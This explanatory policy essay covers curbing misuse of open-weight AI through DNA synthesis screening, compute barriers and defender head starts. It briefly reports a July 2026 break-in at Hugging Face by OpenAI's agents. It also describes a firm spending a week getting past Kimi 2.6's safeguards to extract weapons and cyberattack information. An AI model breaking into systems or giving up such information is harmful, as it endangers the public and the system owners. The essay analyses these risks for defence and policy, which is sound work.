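(misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (effect on the misuses caught ÷ effect on the uses caught)

If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the good it destroys. Suppose there is one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and the average misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. Multiplying these two ratios gives 0.1. A ban blocks all misuses and all legitimate uses, so its result is also 0.1, which means it destroys ten times as much value as it saves. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate uses scores 9 (0.1 × 90% / 1%). If the average misuse instead does a million times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good, even the ban scores 100.

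Nobody can estimate these numbers with any confidence for a rare catastrophe, but the formula helps explain why publication matters so much. A developer can run the filter on a hosted model, but users can remove it once the model is published. Any well-targeted restriction then has to apply to something else the attacker needs.

### Screening orders for DNA

Attackers may need synthetic DNA for some biological attacks. Laboratories order custom DNA over the internet, and some make it themselves on benchtop machines. A supplier that *screens* its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and decides whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological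 know-how and the ability to use it.

American suppliers have mostly screened voluntarily. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips the checks may win the order, because screening costs money and causes delays.

Researchers at MIT tested this system by ordering pieces of DNA from 38 suppliers under a pseudonym. The pieces came from sequences that encode the poison ricin or the 1918 influenza virus, and together the companies shipped more than enough to assemble the complete sequences. The orders were legal because the American rules covered whole sequences but not the pieces. Fleetwood's *'Critical Loophole' in U.S. Biosecurity Rules Allows Legal Assembly* quotes the study, which appeared in Nature Communications. The researchers tested the assembly only with harmless equivalents, and making a live virus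 would still have required a skilled person.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
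- Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) using a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They also have to check who each customer is, report suspicious orders and store their records for eight years or more.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

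Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. NIST will also test suppliers and screening systems itself, much as the MIT researchers did. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The new reporting rules could help with orders split between suppliers, since the screening systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. If each of eight orders has an independent 50% chance of being flagged, the chance that all eight get through is about 0.4%. But a buyer who finds suppliers that don't screen avoids this risk entirely, so getting every supplier to screen matters more than making each supplier's screening perfect.

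The policy doesn't achieve that, because it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays other criticisms from the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could order many pieces of DNA too short to need screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but isn't sure that NIST will get the money for its new work.

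Congress could extend screening to the rest of the American market. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January would make the Commerce Department require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and cover every company that sells in the United States or exports from it. Foreign suppliers with no American customers would still not be covered. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and ChinaTalk wants screening on the agenda of talks between China and the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects the size of the American market to get some foreign companies to screen without a treaty, since they would have to screen to sell there.

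AI may also make screening less reliable. Databases work well on sequences that resemble known threats, but Gammack warns that AI could redesign a sequence so that it looks different and is still dangerous. Researchers have already found such weaknesses and helped to fix them. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) cite this research, published in Science, as an example of international work. They warn that American export rules can delay AI companies' biosecurity tests by a month or more, because sharing some biological information with a foreign colleague requires permission even inside the United States.

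### The hardware barrier

An attacker may also need computing power. Users often compress a model's weights to half a byte each, which would reduce Kimi K3 to about 1,400 gigabytes. That would nearly fill the memory of ten H200 chips and leave little for running the model, so a user would probably want two servers with eight chips each. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day.

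This excludes people who have little money or can't rent servers without attracting attention, but not a company, a government or a reasonably successful criminal gang. War on the Rocks (2026) expects many of the dangers from non-state groups to come from freely available open models. A group that can afford a van and a few months' rent can probably afford a week of computing.

Someone could also run a large model slowly on cheap equipment. Alibaba's Qwen model uses 95 billion of its weights for each token, so a computer storing them at half a byte each would have to read about 48 gigabytes per token. A home computer that reads 7 gigabytes a second from its drive would need nearly seven seconds per token, or about 11 weeks for a million tokens. That speed might be tolerable for someone who wants a few answers about chemistry, but it would make a long cyberattack impractical.

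The hardware barrier weakens as smaller models become more capable. A good home graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, about a 44th of what the compressed K3 needs. If the memory needed for a given ability halves every six months, a model as capable as K3 will fit on that card in a little under three years. If it halves every three months, that will take about 16 months. Epoch AI's finding that models small enough to run at home caught up with the best hosted ones within a year suggests that the faster rate is at least plausible, though small models may do worse on long attacks than on the tests Epoch used.

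Some dangerous models need little hardware. Anderljung and Hazell describe how two researchers in 2021 modified a drug-discovery program to search for toxic molecules. It listed more than 40,000 in a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. Controls on chips would not have prevented this, but controls on the chemicals needed to make a toxin might still limit the harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts many of those chemicals.

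For the largest models, governments could ask cloud companies to check who is renting many chips at once. Anderljung and Hazell note that these companies probably already check customers against American trade blacklists, and suggest extending the checks to others likely to misuse computing power. The companies would need to cooperate across many countries, and they would struggle to tell what a customer's private model was doing. People could also evade some of the checks by using stolen accounts. A company that runs an open model itself and sells access to it can limit misuse more easily, because it can screen requests just as the developer of a hosted model does.

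### A head start for defenders

In computer security, defenders can also try to repair flaws before attackers get a model that can find them. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with *Project Glasswing*. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale and gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

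Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Independent researchers could not check most of these claims at the time because publishing the details would have helped attackers. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said later that month that it had fixed 271 flaws the model had found. When Anthropic announced the project, though, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

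Finding a flaw is only the beginning. Someone has to confirm it and write a patch, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of their most urgent flaws after a patch became available. If *d* is the number of days before a patch is ready, and half of the remaining systems install it every 55 days, the share still exposed after *t* days is

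2^(−(*t* − *d*)/55)

The table applies this to the lag of four to seven months between hosted and open-weight models.

| Time before the patch is ready | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 26% | 8% |
| 90 days (a common deadline for developers) | 69% | 22% |

So a head start of this length is useful but too short. The formula also underestimates how many systems are patched late. It implies that only about 1% of systems would remain exposed a year after the patch, whereas Verizon found that about 8% of the flaws did. Firefox updates itself, but many hospital machines and factory controllers don't, and some old devices will never get a patch.

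The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much damage delays in installing patches can do. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but the attack still spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted hospitals across England. Releasing a patch can even help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and AI makes that comparison faster.

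Glasswing's head start lasted about five months at most, until GLM-5.3. The partners were mostly large organisations that already had good security staff. A small company that never heard about a flaw got some protection if it used a partner's software and kept it up to date, but it got no help with its own code.

### Open models in defenders' hands

Publishing a model's weights ends the head start that early access gives defenders, but it also makes the model available to defenders no developer would have thought to include. Hugging Face was one such defender in July 2026, when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to CBS News, safeguards on hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable, got in the way. The investigators could run an open-weight model without going through a company that controlled access to it.

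This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders when they most need help. It is weaker evidence that defenders need the weights of the newest models, because a developer could have given Hugging Face a less restricted hosted version. But the developer would need to approve such users before an emergency, and it can't know who all of them will be.

Supporters of open weights also argue that outsiders can find and help repair weaknesses in the models themselves. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which then produced dangerous information about weapons and cyberattacks. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the findings. So openness can expose a weakness without anyone repairing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the claim that open models make safeguards easier to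 develop, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Both he and many signers of the open-weights letter have a commercial interest in their positions.

The Hugging Face case supports keeping reasonably capable open models available to defenders. It is much less clear whether defenders need these models on the first day an attacker could use them.

### Can defence keep pace?

Defenders have a better chance in cybersecurity than in biology. A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, and a large company can send it to millions of machines in a day. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a defender could in principle become invulnerable, if it is possible to write code without flaws. Ordinary businesses are unlikely to reach that point, because they also have careless employees and old equipment. But once a flaw is repaired, even a better model can't use it, so defenders can make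 lasting progress.

Defenders can't protect people from a new pathogen the way they patch software. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and even with extraordinarily fast vaccine development, Britain didn't begin vaccinating the public until that December. Defenders have to manufacture and deliver each dose, and they may have to start again for a new pathogen. Chemical weapons are also hard to defend against, because an attacker can choose from so many targets.

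Biology gives defenders more chances to stop an attack before it happens, because the attacker has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave novices little clear help with that work, but this may not last. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. Bad advice was therefore an obstacle as well as lack of manual skill, and better models may reduce it.

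AI can also help biological defenders. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that these uses deserve at least as much attention as the threats. Homeland Security News Wire lists one example, a model from Radical Numerics that reportedly identifies natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. If it works, it could be useful for benchtop DNA machines that run offline. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help against natural outbreaks even if no one misuses AI.

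So the best point to act differs by field. In biology, it is early, while the attacker is still trying to get materials, because little works well after a pathogen is released. In cybersecurity, it is later, at the systems under attack, because an attacker with the weights needs hardly any materials that someone could withhold.

### An excuse for publishing?

Critics can reasonably object that relying on these defences gives developers an excuse to release models. The company that publishes a model gains users and publicity, while hospitals, software maintainers and DNA suppliers pay for the defences. The promise of better defences may also make a release look safer than it is, since they often arrive late. The November screening policy came out 15 months after its deadline, and NIST's part in it still depends on funding.

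AI companies' enthusiasm for DNA screening adds to this suspicion, because the burden falls on another industry. In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The letter calls it one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures available, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers, who would have to do the screening, also signed the letter, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) points out. FAI is a think tank that helped organise the letter.

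The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, including choices they make long before it happens. This makes it useful for correcting the view that misuse is only a problem for defenders.

The objection is right about future releases, but it doesn't help with models people already have. Giving up on screening or patching would not bring back any copies of Kimi K3. Defenders would need both even if every developer stopped publishing, because thieves can steal weights and rivals can rebuild them. Governments could also make developers pay more of the cost of defences. Anderljung and Hazell point to American credit card law, which limits how much a customer can lose to fraud and so gives banks a reason to prevent it. A developer that had to help pay for defences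 before publishing would have a similar reason to take care.

Governments can also judge a planned release by the defences that already exist. When a developer wants to publish a model with strong virology skills, governments shouldn't count on a screening system that won't be in full force until October 2027 and doesn't cover private buyers.
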